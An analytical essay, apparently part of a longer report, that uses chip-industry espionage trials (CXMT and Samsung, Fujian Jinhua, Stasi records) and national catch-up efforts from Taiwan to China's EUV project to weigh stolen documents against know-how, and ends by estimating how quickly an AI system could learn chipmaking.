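When Intel copied one of its own factories, its engineers had the documents, the people who used them and a working plant to inspect. A company that steals a rival's process doesn't get the plant and may not get the people. Espionage is a rough natural experiment because it sometimes separates documents from the people and machines that normally go with them. If stolen documents alone were enough to make chips, the unwritten part of the process could not matter much, but it would matter a great deal if thieves with good documents got nowhere until they hired people who had used them.

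Much of the evidence comes from criminal trials, where prosecutors have reason to stress the value of the stolen documents, and defendants how much engineers could have remembered or worked out themselves.

### Six hundred steps in a notebook

The best-documented case involves ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), now China's largest maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. CXMT was founded in Hefei in 2016, the year Samsung became the first company to make DRAM with an 18-nanometre process. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing that process.

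South Korean prosecutors allege that CXMT had Samsung's process recipe within months. According to *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025), they say a Samsung researcher copied about 600 process steps by hand into a company notebook, thinking security staff would easily detect copied files or photographs. The researcher then allegedly gave the notebook to a former Samsung manager who had become CXMT's head of development.

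The Korean news report *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) identifies the researcher only as Park and says that the notes filled 12 sheets. At about 50 steps a sheet, Park had room for only a line or so on each step. *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the notes included gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and settings for the light-sensitive coating. So Park could have recorded what to do at each step, but could hardly have explained why, or what to try if the step went wrong.

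CXMT was also hiring people who might know such things. Prosecutors say that its former Samsung staff first tried, starting in August 2016, to write an 18-nanometre recipe from their collective memory, without the notebook (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*). According to the prosecutors, the engineers' experience was not enough (summarised in Dexter, 2026, *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung*). The documents then gave CXMT a production plan that named suppliers and machine models.

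If that is right, experienced people failed without the document and succeeded with it. But Park is said to have copied the recipe in September 2016, about a month after the first attempt began. That is far too short a time to find out whether engineers could have rebuilt a 600-step recipe from memory.

It is also unclear what completed the recipe. A former Samsung employee named Jeon, who planned equipment purchases at CXMT, described the first version as poor. The 615-step version came together quickly after Park arrived, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. But *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that prosecutors linked the recipe's growth from 536 to 615 steps to the hiring of an expert in ion implantation, which means firing charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. They treated the 79 extra steps as a sign of stolen Samsung technology,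 but the expert could have supplied some of them from experience. The notebook and the people who could read it arrived too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

### Jeon's testimony and the verdicts

In August 2026 Jeon told a Seoul court that CXMT's leaders had meant to steal Samsung's recipe from the beginning. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* quotes Jeon as saying that CXMT had no research facilities when it was founded and "no intention of developing technology through its own research". Jeon also pointed to a single order in 2018 for about 1.5 trillion won of equipment, and argued that no company would risk that much at once without a recipe that was sure to work.

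The argument about the order is reasonable, but Jeon is not an ideal witness. Jeon denied the charges throughout the first trial and confessed only on appeal. The appeal court then cited Jeon's testimony in other CXMT leak cases as one reason for a shorter sentence. Jeon also changed position on the most relevant question, claiming at the first trial that former Samsung engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory and on appeal that this was impossible. Neither answer deserves much weight, since Jeon had worked only with processes down to 40 nanometres and claimed not to understand the 18-nanometre one.

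Most of the other defendants say they did not know the recipe was stolen, and that former Samsung engineers had pooled their experience and memories to develop the process. Prosecutors reply that CXMT's materials were a 98.2% match for Samsung's. It isn't clear what was compared, but if it was recipe steps, only about 11 of the 615 differed, and that close a match would be hard to produce from memory.

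The trials also give some idea of how CXMT's staff checked the information. One defendant, Lee, was responsible for lithography, the steps that print the patterns. Jeon testified that even if a colleague had updated the lithography file in Lee's absence, Lee would still have had to review it and decide (진, 2026, *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*). Lee's lawyer answered that colleagues already had all this information before Lee joined, and that no email, message or file record tied Lee to it. Another defendant's lawyer said the client had drawn diagrams for only the first 309 steps. Both sides therefore describe a recipe divided among specialists, though they disagree about how much the specialists added.

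The courts have so far convicted two people who presented CXMT's investment plan in 2016. Jeon received a seven-year sentence in April 2026. The appeal court cut it to five years in October, partly because Jeon had not worked directly on development. Kim, the first head of development, received six years from an appeal court, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. Verdicts for six more defendants are due on 17 February 2027, and prosecutors have asked for sentences of between 3 and 15 years. Park is believed to be in China and is wanted by Interpol. CXMT had not commented when prosecutors announced the charges in December 2025.

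### From recipe to product

Some accounts date CXMT's first mass production to 2019 and others to 2023, which makes a large difference to any estimate of delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | CXMT planned to have Samsung's recipe, according to prosecutors |
| July 2017 | Planned end of research and development |
| August 2018 | Planned start of production, at 10,000 wafers a month |
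| September 2019 | CXMT announces mass production of its first DRAM chip |
| 2023 | CXMT mass-produces 18-nanometre DRAM, according to Korean accounts |

The two dates probably refer to different generations of memory. In September 2019 CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, announced that the company was mass-producing an 18-nanometre chip (TechNode, *Chinese firm begins to mass produce first locally designed DRAM chip*, 2019). *China Expected to Have First Self-Designed DRAM Chip by Year End* (Luo and Jia, 2019) reports that production had started but no chips had been delivered yet. The analysis firm TechInsights later took one of the chips apart and listed it as 22 nanometres (*CXMT 2x nm (22 nm) 8 Gb DDR4 Memory Design Periphery*). TechPowerUp, also drawing on TechInsights, lists CXMT's first generation as 23 nanometres and its second as 18. So from about the end of 2019 CXMT seems to have sold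 a coarser memory than it advertised, and it seems to have reached mass production at 18 nanometres in 2023. The dates are not fully settled, because one of the Tom's Hardware articles reports that CXMT was shipping 17-nanometre memory in volume in 2022.

How long CXMT took to turn Samsung's recipe into a product depends on where its first generation came from. If CXMT was already following the recipe but could not yet make the features as small, the first product took about three years. But the first generation may have come mainly from elsewhere. AnandTech's *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP* credits technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. If so, Samsung's recipe took six to seven years to reach mass production, longer than the five years Samsung spent developing the process.

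Three years is not long for a company that began without a factory. TSMC took about three and a half years from the start of construction in Arizona to high-volume production, even though it already ran the process and had experienced staff to help. If the shorter estimate is right, missing know-how added little detectable delay beyond the time needed to build and equip a fab.

If the longer estimate is right, missing know-how could have added several years. But CXMT was also hiring thousands of people and learning to run a memory factory from scratch, whereas Samsung had been running them for decades. Prosecutors also say that in June 2020 CXMT illegally obtained process technology from SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, through a subcontractor. If so, CXMT still lacked some of the technology it wanted after nearly four years with Samsung's recipe.

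Prosecutors have not established how long CXMT would have taken without the recipe. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT mass-produced comparable memory two years earlier than expected, but does not say whose expectation. It notes that CXMT would have had to adjust the recipe for its own machines and materials and then test the result. The stolen recipe could plausibly have saved CXMT two years, but this report is weak evidence for that figure.

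### Fujian Jinhua, which had files and people but lost its suppliers

Fujian Jinhua, a second state-backed Chinese memory company, also started in 2016 and did much worse. It paid UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop a DRAM process for it. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese arm of Micron, the American memory company, and some of them brought confidential Micron files.

In October 2018, as Jinhua was preparing to start production, the US government barred American companies from supplying it without a licence. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the fab, UMC suspended its work on the project, and Jinhua did not start volume production on schedule. American prosecutors also charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing Micron's secrets. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

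Jinhua's failure can't show that documents are useless without people, because its partner had hired Micron's people as well as receiving Micron's files. Sanctions explain the sudden stop well enough, but we don't know whether Jinhua would otherwise have reached good yields, because it never had the chance to run its production line for long with its suppliers' help.

The sanctions cut off machines, spare parts and the equipment makers' engineers, who know how to install the machines and get them working. A stolen Micron file could not replace the engineers, because their knowledge belonged to other companies. This is the kind of distributed knowledge Hanson had in mind, and a thief would have to steal from dozens of firms to get all of it. CXMT, by contrast, could still buy foreign equipment while building its first production line. By late 2019, its Chinese competitors had shut down or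 were years from production, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT Becomes First Chinese DRAM Maker to Complete Fab*.

A more recent case in Taiwan is a poor test of whether stolen secrets let a company copy a chip process. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers over secrets from the company's 2-nanometre process. One had moved to Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win orders for its etching machines. An equipment supplier can use part of a recipe to improve one machine without having to make the whole process work.

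### Twenty years of East German spying

The one broad statistical study, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), covers a whole economy instead of a single company. It uses records from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, whose foreign intelligence service kept a database called SIRA of what its sources abroad sent home. According to Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, the total was 189,725 pieces of information between 1970 and 1989, each with its date of receipt and the source's code name.

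Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries where East German spies had sent more information. They measured total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that the amount of labour and capital it uses doesn't explain. West German industries were more productive by this measure.

East Germany's spying did narrow its productivity gap with West Germany. ITIF (2022), a Washington technology policy think tank, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information (roughly, a typical difference in how much arrived) reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

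That is a large return for a spying programme, but it left most of the gap in place. ITIF (2020), discussing an earlier version of the study, gives West German productivity as 3.6 times East Germany's. On that figure, a ratio 13.3% lower would have put the West about 4.2 times ahead:

3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.133) ≈ 4.2.

Twenty years of stolen information therefore cut the West's lead from about 4.2 times to 3.6. The earlier version put the overall effect at 10.3%, so the size depends on the estimation method. It also found that spying raised productivity in electronics by 41%.

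How much stolen documents helped seems to have depended on their quality and on what the recipients already knew. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains, which fits the idea that one good recipe can be worth more than thousands of ordinary reports. The gains were also larger in industries that were already closer to the West German level. The likely reason is absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to use its existing knowledge to understand and apply knowledge from outside. An East German engineer who already ran a similar process could see what a stolen setting was for, while one in a less advanced industry might have had neither the machine nor the training to use it.

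The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that the government was also favouring with money and trained staff, in which case the study overstates the effect of spying. Productivity is also hard to measure in a planned economy, where the state sets prices, and we can't tell from the number of items in an archive whether any factory used them. But because the sources were mostly sending information home, not moving East with their skills, the study is better evidence than the CXMT case on what explicit knowledge can do without the people who produced it. That knowledge seems to have helped noticeably, mainly where the readers were already competent.

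### Recipe or people?

One reading of these cases is that a recipe conveys most of the value, since CXMT's recipe came together quickly after Park arrived and the order of steps changed little afterwards. The other is that recipes work only for people with the right experience, and CXMT behaved as if it believed this. Prosecutors say that three of its later developers, all formerly at Samsung, each received between 1.5 and 3 billion won over four to six years, or three to five times their Samsung pay.

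The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the job. The recipe saved CXMT much of the search for a workable sequence of steps, but people still had to adjust the machines and find out why a batch had failed. The weak point in the first reading is that none of the chip cases involves a company that had a full recipe and open access to suppliers but nobody who had done similar work. The nearest comparison is the Soviet bomb programme, where Khariton thought Fuchs's documents had not saved much experimental work.

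The second reading doesn't imply a long delay, though. The highest reported pay, 3 billion won, is about $2 million at the exchange rate Diep Anh uses. Zhu put the investment in CXMT's chip project at about 150 billion yuan, or $21 billion, by September 2019. A hundred engineers at that pay would have cost about 1% of the investment. Where experienced people are willing to move, their know-how is one of the cheaper things a new chipmaker needs, and a rich AI company could hire them too, without stealing anything. The need for their know-how becomes a serious obstacle mainly when laws, loyalty or sanctions keep them away.

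An AI system that had the recipe but no such colleagues would have to do the checking and adjusting itself. None of these cases tests whether it could, but they suggest that it would not start from nothing and that its progress would depend heavily on access to real machines and test results.

A stolen recipe also only lets a company make what its rival has already made. By the time CXMT was mass-producing 18-nanometre memory in 2023, Samsung had been making it for about seven years. CXMT has since reached 16 nanometres, despite American restrictions on its equipment, but TechPowerUp still put it about three years behind the leading companies. Like Copy Exactly, theft could therefore help AI developers get more chips of an existing kind, but not the better processes that the chip-production loop would need next.

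## National efforts to catch up in chipmaking

Like CXMT, many chipmakers have been well funded but years behind. Since the 1960s, Taiwan, South Korea, the Soviet Union and China have all tried to catch up with the world's leading chipmakers. Taiwan and South Korea succeeded, the Soviet Union failed, and China has closed some gaps but not others. The countries with the best access to experienced people generally progressed fastest, as we would expect if missing know-how were the main obstacle. But those countries could also buy the machines and sell the chips, so their success is only partial evidence that know-how was the main obstacle.

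### Absorptive capacity

Stolen information helped East Germany's more advanced industries most, probably because they had more absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularised the term in a 1990 article of that name. They argued that an organisation's absorptive capacity depends mostly on what it already knows about related subjects.

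If Cohen and Levinthal are right, research produces new results and also keeps a company able to follow other people's. A company that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may eventually be unable to tell which outside advances matter, and fall further behind without noticing. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a company could fully fix this by hiring experts, because some of the knowledge it needs is about the company itself, such as who knows what and which department would have to change its methods.

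Using a survey of American research managers, they found that companies' research spending varied with how hard outside knowledge was to learn from, broadly as they had predicted. This is only indirect evidence about how fast anyone learned. The idea can also become circular, as tacit knowledge can, if people infer from a country's success that its absorptive capacity must have been high. Avoiding this requires looking at what the country's engineers knew before they started. On that measure, the Soviet Union, which already had its own semiconductor industry, should have beaten Taiwan, which mostly assembled chips that foreign companies had made.

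### Taiwan's licence from RCA

In March 1976 a Taiwanese state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), signed an agreement to license a chipmaking process from the American electronics company RCA. The process made features about 7 microns wide, which put it a generation or two behind the leading companies, who were already moving to 5 microns and below. Taiwan had no commercial fab of its own to run it in.

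The agreement cost about $3.5 million and covered training as well as documents. About 40 Taiwanese engineers went to RCA's American plants, where they split up to learn circuit design, processing, testing and equipment maintenance. This is close to what Nelson and Winter recommended for copying a plant, since each person learned one job from someone who already did it. ITRI's demonstration plant opened in October 1977, 19 months after the agreement. According to Taiwanese accounts, its yield reached about 70% within months, higher than RCA's own.

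Learning an old process from a willing teacher therefore delayed Taiwan by less than two years, and Taiwan spent some of that time building the plant. Despite the licence, TSMC's process was still about two generations behind the leaders' when ITRI and the Dutch company Philips helped set up the company in 1987.

TSMC closed the rest of the gap slowly, and largely through its own research. Around 2000 it turned down IBM's process for wiring chips with copper and developed its own. Its Taiwanese rival UMC worked with IBM and got to market later. A single comparison is weak evidence, but the result is what Cohen and Levinthal would have expected. TSMC didn't take a clear lead until about 2018, more than forty years after the RCA agreement.

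Those forty years greatly overstate how long the learning took. For much of that time, TSMC wasn't trying to lead. It made chips that other companies designed, and many customers were happy with an older process if it was cheap and reliable, so TSMC could earn money from millions of wafers while it learned. It could also buy the same machines as everybody else.

### South Korea's memory chips

Samsung had made simple chips for products such as watches since the mid-1970s. In February 1983 it announced that it would make DRAM, and it began about four years behind the American and Japanese leaders.

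Samsung used nearly every legal means of learning at once. It licensed a design for a 64-kilobit memory chip from Micron, which was short of money, and process technology from a small Californian company. It sent engineers abroad for training and opened a laboratory in California, staffed with Korean-born engineers who had worked for American chipmakers. Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) describes how the Californian team and a team in Korea worked on the same chips in parallel, helping and competing with each other. The Korean team was ahead by the one-megabit generation.

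Samsung had a working 64-kilobit chip before the end of 1983. According to Kim, its lag behind the leaders then shrank from about four years to two at the next generation and one at the generation after that. In 1992 Samsung was the first company to develop a 64-megabit chip, and it became the largest DRAM maker at about the same time. The chip dates are for working samples, and mass production usually took longer, but by that measure Samsung covered about thirteen years' worth of the leaders' progress in nine years.

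Know-how was a serious problem for Samsung at first, but hiring and training largely solved it. Financing the business was harder. Memory prices collapsed soon after Samsung started selling, and the company lost heavily for several years. Intel and other American companies gave up on DRAM during the same slump. Samsung survived because the rest of its group could pay for the losses, and because prices recovered after the United States and Japan agreed in 1986 to stop Japanese companies selling chips so cheaply. Without that agreement, Samsung might have failed even with the same engineers and the same rate of learning.

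Memory also suited a newcomer because DRAM is a standard product, and a computer maker can replace one company's chip with another's. The industry quadrupled the capacity of its chips about every three years, so Samsung knew years in advance what it would have to make next.

### The Soviet policy of copying

The Soviet Union began from a stronger scientific position. In the early 1960s it was only a few years behind the United States in microelectronics, and it built a city for the industry, Zelenograd, outside Moscow. According to Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022), Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the industry, then decided that the quickest way to catch up was to copy American chips exactly. Soviet spies and students brought back samples, and smugglers later brought machines.

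To copy a chip, engineers first dissolve its casing in acid. They then photograph the circuit under a microscope, strip off a layer and photograph the next one, down to the silicon. The photographs show the layout well, and in the 1960s and 1970s a patient team could use them to trace every transistor. But they don't record manufacturing details such as how hot the furnace was, how pure the gases were or how long each step took. Soviet engineers who copied chips had to work those out themselves, with poorer materials and equipment.

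Miller cites a 1985 CIA study, which found that Soviet factories regularly produced copies of Intel and Motorola processors about five years after the originals. This is a much better record than the word "failure" suggests, because the Soviet industry had to improve as fast as the American one to stay five years behind for a long time.

It never caught up, however, because a copier can't start until the original is on sale. And a constant lag becomes more costly as chips improve. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chip that is five years behind has

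2^(5/2) ≈ 5.7

times fewer transistors than the newest one.

Low absorptive capacity in the ordinary sense doesn't adequately explain the Soviet failure to catch up, since Soviet physicists and engineers clearly understood what they were copying. Cohen and Levinthal's theory may still explain part of it, because the order to copy took people away from original design work, which builds an industry's ability to judge new ideas. Western export controls also kept out much of the best equipment. The main customer was the military, which wanted relatively few chips, while Samsung and TSMC made huge numbers for demanding buyers and so had many more learning cycles. Miller gives weight to all of these factors, and their effects are hard to separate because they operated together for decades.

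### SMIC, and chips made without EUV

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, opened in 2000 with a founder and many engineers from Taiwan's chip industry. In 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, who had been a senior researcher at TSMC and then worked for Samsung. SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre-class chips by about 2021, about three years after TSMC. So far this looks much like South Korea's experience.

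SMIC can't buy EUV machines. Laboratory staff at the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a recent SMIC chip, the main processor in a Huawei phone, to see how SMIC manages without them. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, report that the chip fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 108 million for a chip made with TSMC's N6 process, which dates from about 2020.

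SMIC does this by using older machines several times over. These print with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. For the finest parts of the transistors, SMIC appears to print lines spaced 128 nanometres apart, then coat the sides of each line and remove the line itself, leaving two thin walls in its place. Repeating this gives four walls for each original line, spaced 32 nanometres apart. An EUV machine can print many patterns of this kind in a single exposure. SMIC's method needs more steps, each of which has to line up with the last, and every extra step increases the risk of ruining the chip.

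An experienced TSMC engineer would probably do somewhat better with SMIC's machines, but would need the same extra steps. Ahmad and Wagner also found that the fins in SMIC's transistors, thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, were taller relative to their width than those in the TSMC chip. Such fins are difficult to make. The measurements come from a handful of samples, but they don't suggest that SMIC lacks skill. Most of its handicap at this generation seems to come from lacking a machine it isn't allowed to buy.

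SMIC is still falling behind the leading chipmakers. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter that mocks the excitement about SMIC's latest process, puts the company six years behind, up from four in 2023. If both figures are right, SMIC took three years to make the progress that the leaders made in about one. Ahmad and Wagner agree that China isn't closing the gap, and they expect SMIC's next steps to be harder because it has already used most of the techniques for extending DUV lithography.

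Sanctions have helped SMIC in one respect, by removing foreign competition at home. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). A lack of money or customers therefore can't be holding SMIC back much. Chinese contract chipmakers in general make good money on older kinds of chip, but a gap remains in lithography, advanced measuring equipment and the newest processes (Hsiao, 2026, *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*).

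### What is known about SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced processes, and outsiders can't work them out by examining a working chip. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. That figure may not reflect SMIC's production alone, because TSMC had made many of the dies, the pieces of silicon that go into the finished chips. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which put the number of TSMC-made dies at more than 2 million. The think tank also says about 75% of chips survive packaging, when Huawei joins two dies together, but that is separate from the wafer yield.

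Huawei's designs offer a further clue. Epoch AI reports that each AI chip in Huawei's 2025 model contained two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while its successor has two of about 400. The likely reason is yield, since Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that have no defect is

yield = e^(−D × A).

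If D were 0.2, an invented figure, about 26% of 6.65-square-centimetre dies would work, compared with about 45% of 4-square-centimetre dies. Huawei could therefore raise its yield a lot by making smaller dies, without SMIC's engineers learning anything new. A company confident of its supplier's yields would have less reason to do this, so the switch to smaller dies suggests that SMIC still has more defects than TSMC, though it doesn't show how many more.

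The amount of advanced capacity may matter as much as yield. In what it called a conservative estimate, SemiAnalysis projected that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. This fits the earlier evidence that design know-how is easier to acquire than manufacturing know-how.

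Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has made SMIC license its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. This will be a useful test of how quickly a company can transfer such a process when told to cooperate, though SMIC may not teach Hua Hong well if it is reluctant.

### China's lithography machines

China's other route is to build the machines itself. The more modest part of this effort is immersion lithography, a form of DUV printing that puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, planned to make five such machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025.

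ASML has been improving the speed and yield of its machines for two decades, and Aishengna's first ones will probably be worse. Normally nobody would buy them, but Chinese chipmakers fear losing access to ASML's machines and repair staff, so they may accept a poor machine that they can rely on getting. This would give Aishengna customers whose complaints it could learn from. Export controls therefore slow China down at first but also create a market in which its toolmakers can gain experience.

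Lithography is also unusually hard. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in machines for etching and for depositing films. KLA is better known for measuring equipment and isn't a leader in etching, but the comparison still shows that China's progress varies greatly by type of machine.

The EUV project is much more ambitious. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype machine in early 2025. The machine fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips by December 2025. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The account depends largely on two anonymous sources.

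Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and the sources said it would have been nearly impossible without them. The project offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000, and some recruits worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of lithography machines while a camera films each desk. Other parts come from old ASML machines and auctions. Know-how was clearly necessary to the project, but much of it moved with the engineers who were hired.

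But hiring from ASML couldn't supply the knowledge held only by staff at Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines. An EUV machine makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, and it focuses the light with these mirrors, each of which takes months to make. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* explains that if such a mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. The project had recruited a former head of ASML's light-source technology, and its prototype does produce light, but Reuters names optics as the main reason the machine is so far behind. Secrecy may make this gap in knowledge worse, since Huawei, which coordinates the work, keeps its teams apart and doesn't tell them what the others are doing.

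TSMC can't make EUV mirrors either, but it has never had to, because it can buy a finished machine and have ASML's engineers install and maintain it. Chinese engineers' lack of knowledge about mirrors is a serious obstacle only because export controls prevent China from buying the machine. The effects of the missing knowledge and the export controls can't really be separated, since each would matter much less without the other.

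### Fifteen watts

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source. The company says about 90% of its parts are Chinese, and it is reportedly three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Its output is just over 15 watts, while ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz, 2026, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*). ASML's newer machines use even more powerful sources.

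Power matters because the chemical on the wafer needs a certain amount of light before it reacts. ASML specified about 125 wafers an hour for its 250-watt machines. If everything else were equal, a 15-watt source would allow

125 × 15/250 = 7.5

wafers an hour. A fab couldn't make money at that speed, though it might be enough for experiments.

Langdao's light source uses a 1,000-watt laser and turns about 1.5% of its power into usable light. At the same efficiency, producing 250 watts of usable light would take a laser of nearly 17,000 watts, and the extra heat and tin debris would threaten the mirrors. Langdao says the source can run continuously for 100 hours, or about four days, but a commercial machine has to run almost all the time for months. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) adds that these are the company's own figures for a low-power model,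 which may not have been the one on display.

Langdao was only two years old, but a company's age is a poor guide to how long its staff have been in the field, so the prototype doesn't show that outsiders can learn this very quickly. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* ("Thickness Determines Speed", 2026) attributes the prototype to what had built up beforehand, not to sudden genius. That prior accumulation is a form of absorptive capacity.

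Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that outside specialists doubt China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years, and that they see the announcements partly as a way to attract funding and press for looser export controls. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, recalls similar excitement a few years ago about a Chinese DUV machine, but has yet to hear of it in mass production. Ahn also points out that a South Korean company makes EUV light for inspection equipment, but nobody takes this as a sign that it will soon compete with ASML.

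### ASML's eighteen years

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and installed machines at research partners from 2006. Its customers began commercial production in 2018 and 2019. The company almost ran out of money during that time. The usual comparison of those 18 years with the three to five that China's planners allow makes the Chinese schedule look unrealistic.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because China's target for 2028 or 2030 is to make working chips on the prototype, not to manufacture them at a profit. The closest equivalent in ASML's history is probably its first research installation, which came five years after its prototype. 2030 would also be five years after China's prototype. If China then took as long as ASML did to get from that stage to commercial production, it would get there in about 2043.

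China will probably need less time than that. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works. It can also avoid approaches that ASML tried and abandoned, if the people it hired remember them. But China can't buy from the best suppliers in the world or test its machines in customers' fabs, as ASML could. A date in the 2030s seems more likely than 2028 or 2043, but the evidence doesn't support anything more exact. By then, ASML's customers will probably be widely using its next generation of EUV machines.

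### What held each effort back

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Soviet Union | China: SMIC | China: EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | A process one or two generations old (1976) | About 4 years (1983) | A few years (early 1960s) | About 3 years at 7 nm (2021) | 24 years between first prototypes |
| Means of learning | Licence, training abroad | Licences, training abroad, hired engineers | Reverse engineering, spying, smuggled machines | Hired engineers, imported machines | Hired engineers, reverse engineering, second-hand parts |
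| Result | Working plant in 19 months, clear lead by about 2018 | Level with the leaders in 9 years | Still about 5 years behind in 1985 | About 6 years behind in 2026 | Light, but no chips by December 2025 |
| Lack of know-how | Training solved most of it | Serious at first | Serious in manufacturing | Probably moderate | Serious, above all in optics |
| Export controls | Minor | Minor | Serious | The main obstacle | Decisive |
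| Money | State funding was enough | Heavy early losses | Hard to judge | Plentiful | Plentiful |
| Market access | Good, through foreign customers | Good, with help from the 1986 agreement | Poor, mostly military | Strong at home | Strong at home, once there is a product |
| Moving frontier | Manageable, since older chips still sold | Fast but predictable | Serious for a copier | Serious | Serious |

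The entries for the five obstacles are judgements, but the pattern is fairly strong. Like the others, Taiwan and South Korea lacked know-how at the start, but they could buy machines, hire or visit experts, and sell what they made. No effort in the table failed because of missing know-how alone.

### The efforts that nobody writes about

Samsung and TSMC aren't a fair sample of catch-up efforts, because people study them for having succeeded. Catch-up times estimated from those two would be much too short. Taiwan's memory-chip makers licensed foreign technology for years and had a similar supply of engineers to TSMC's, but they never caught up with Samsung.

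Many failures have little to do with know-how, though. India's state-owned Semiconductor Complex also licensed an American process and was making chips by the mid-1980s, but a fire destroyed its fab in 1989, and rebuilding took years. In Wuhan, HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC, to lead an advanced chip project. The company ran out of money before it produced anything, and the local government took it over in 2020. Counting both as failed attempts to learn chipmaking would overstate how hard chipmaking is to learn.

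The Chinese evidence has its own bias toward successes, because companies exhibit the prototypes that work and laboratories can take apart only the chips that went on sale. People who want tighter export controls and people who want looser ones also both have reasons to exaggerate China's progress.

### An AI system inside the leading firm

Catch-up times mostly measure how long an outsider takes to reach a point that someone else has already reached. An AI system working with TSMC or ASML would start at that point. It would have the current recipes, the machine records, experienced staff to question and cooperative suppliers, so most of the obstacles in the table wouldn't apply. The Soviet Union's decades and SMIC's six years are therefore poor forecasts of the delay it would face.

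These national efforts are more relevant to an AI developer that the leading firms refuse to work with. China's AI companies are already in that position, and as a result they have fewer chips, which are several years out of date. Even in their case, a better AI system could not close SMIC's gap through learning alone, because much of that gap comes from lacking a machine.

Taiwan's 19 months may be the most useful catch-up figure for estimating how quickly an AI system with a cooperative teacher could learn. It suggests that people with relevant training can learn a whole chip process in that time while also building the plant. But the process was old and simple by modern standards, so TSMC's recent transfer to Arizona is a better guide to moving a current one.

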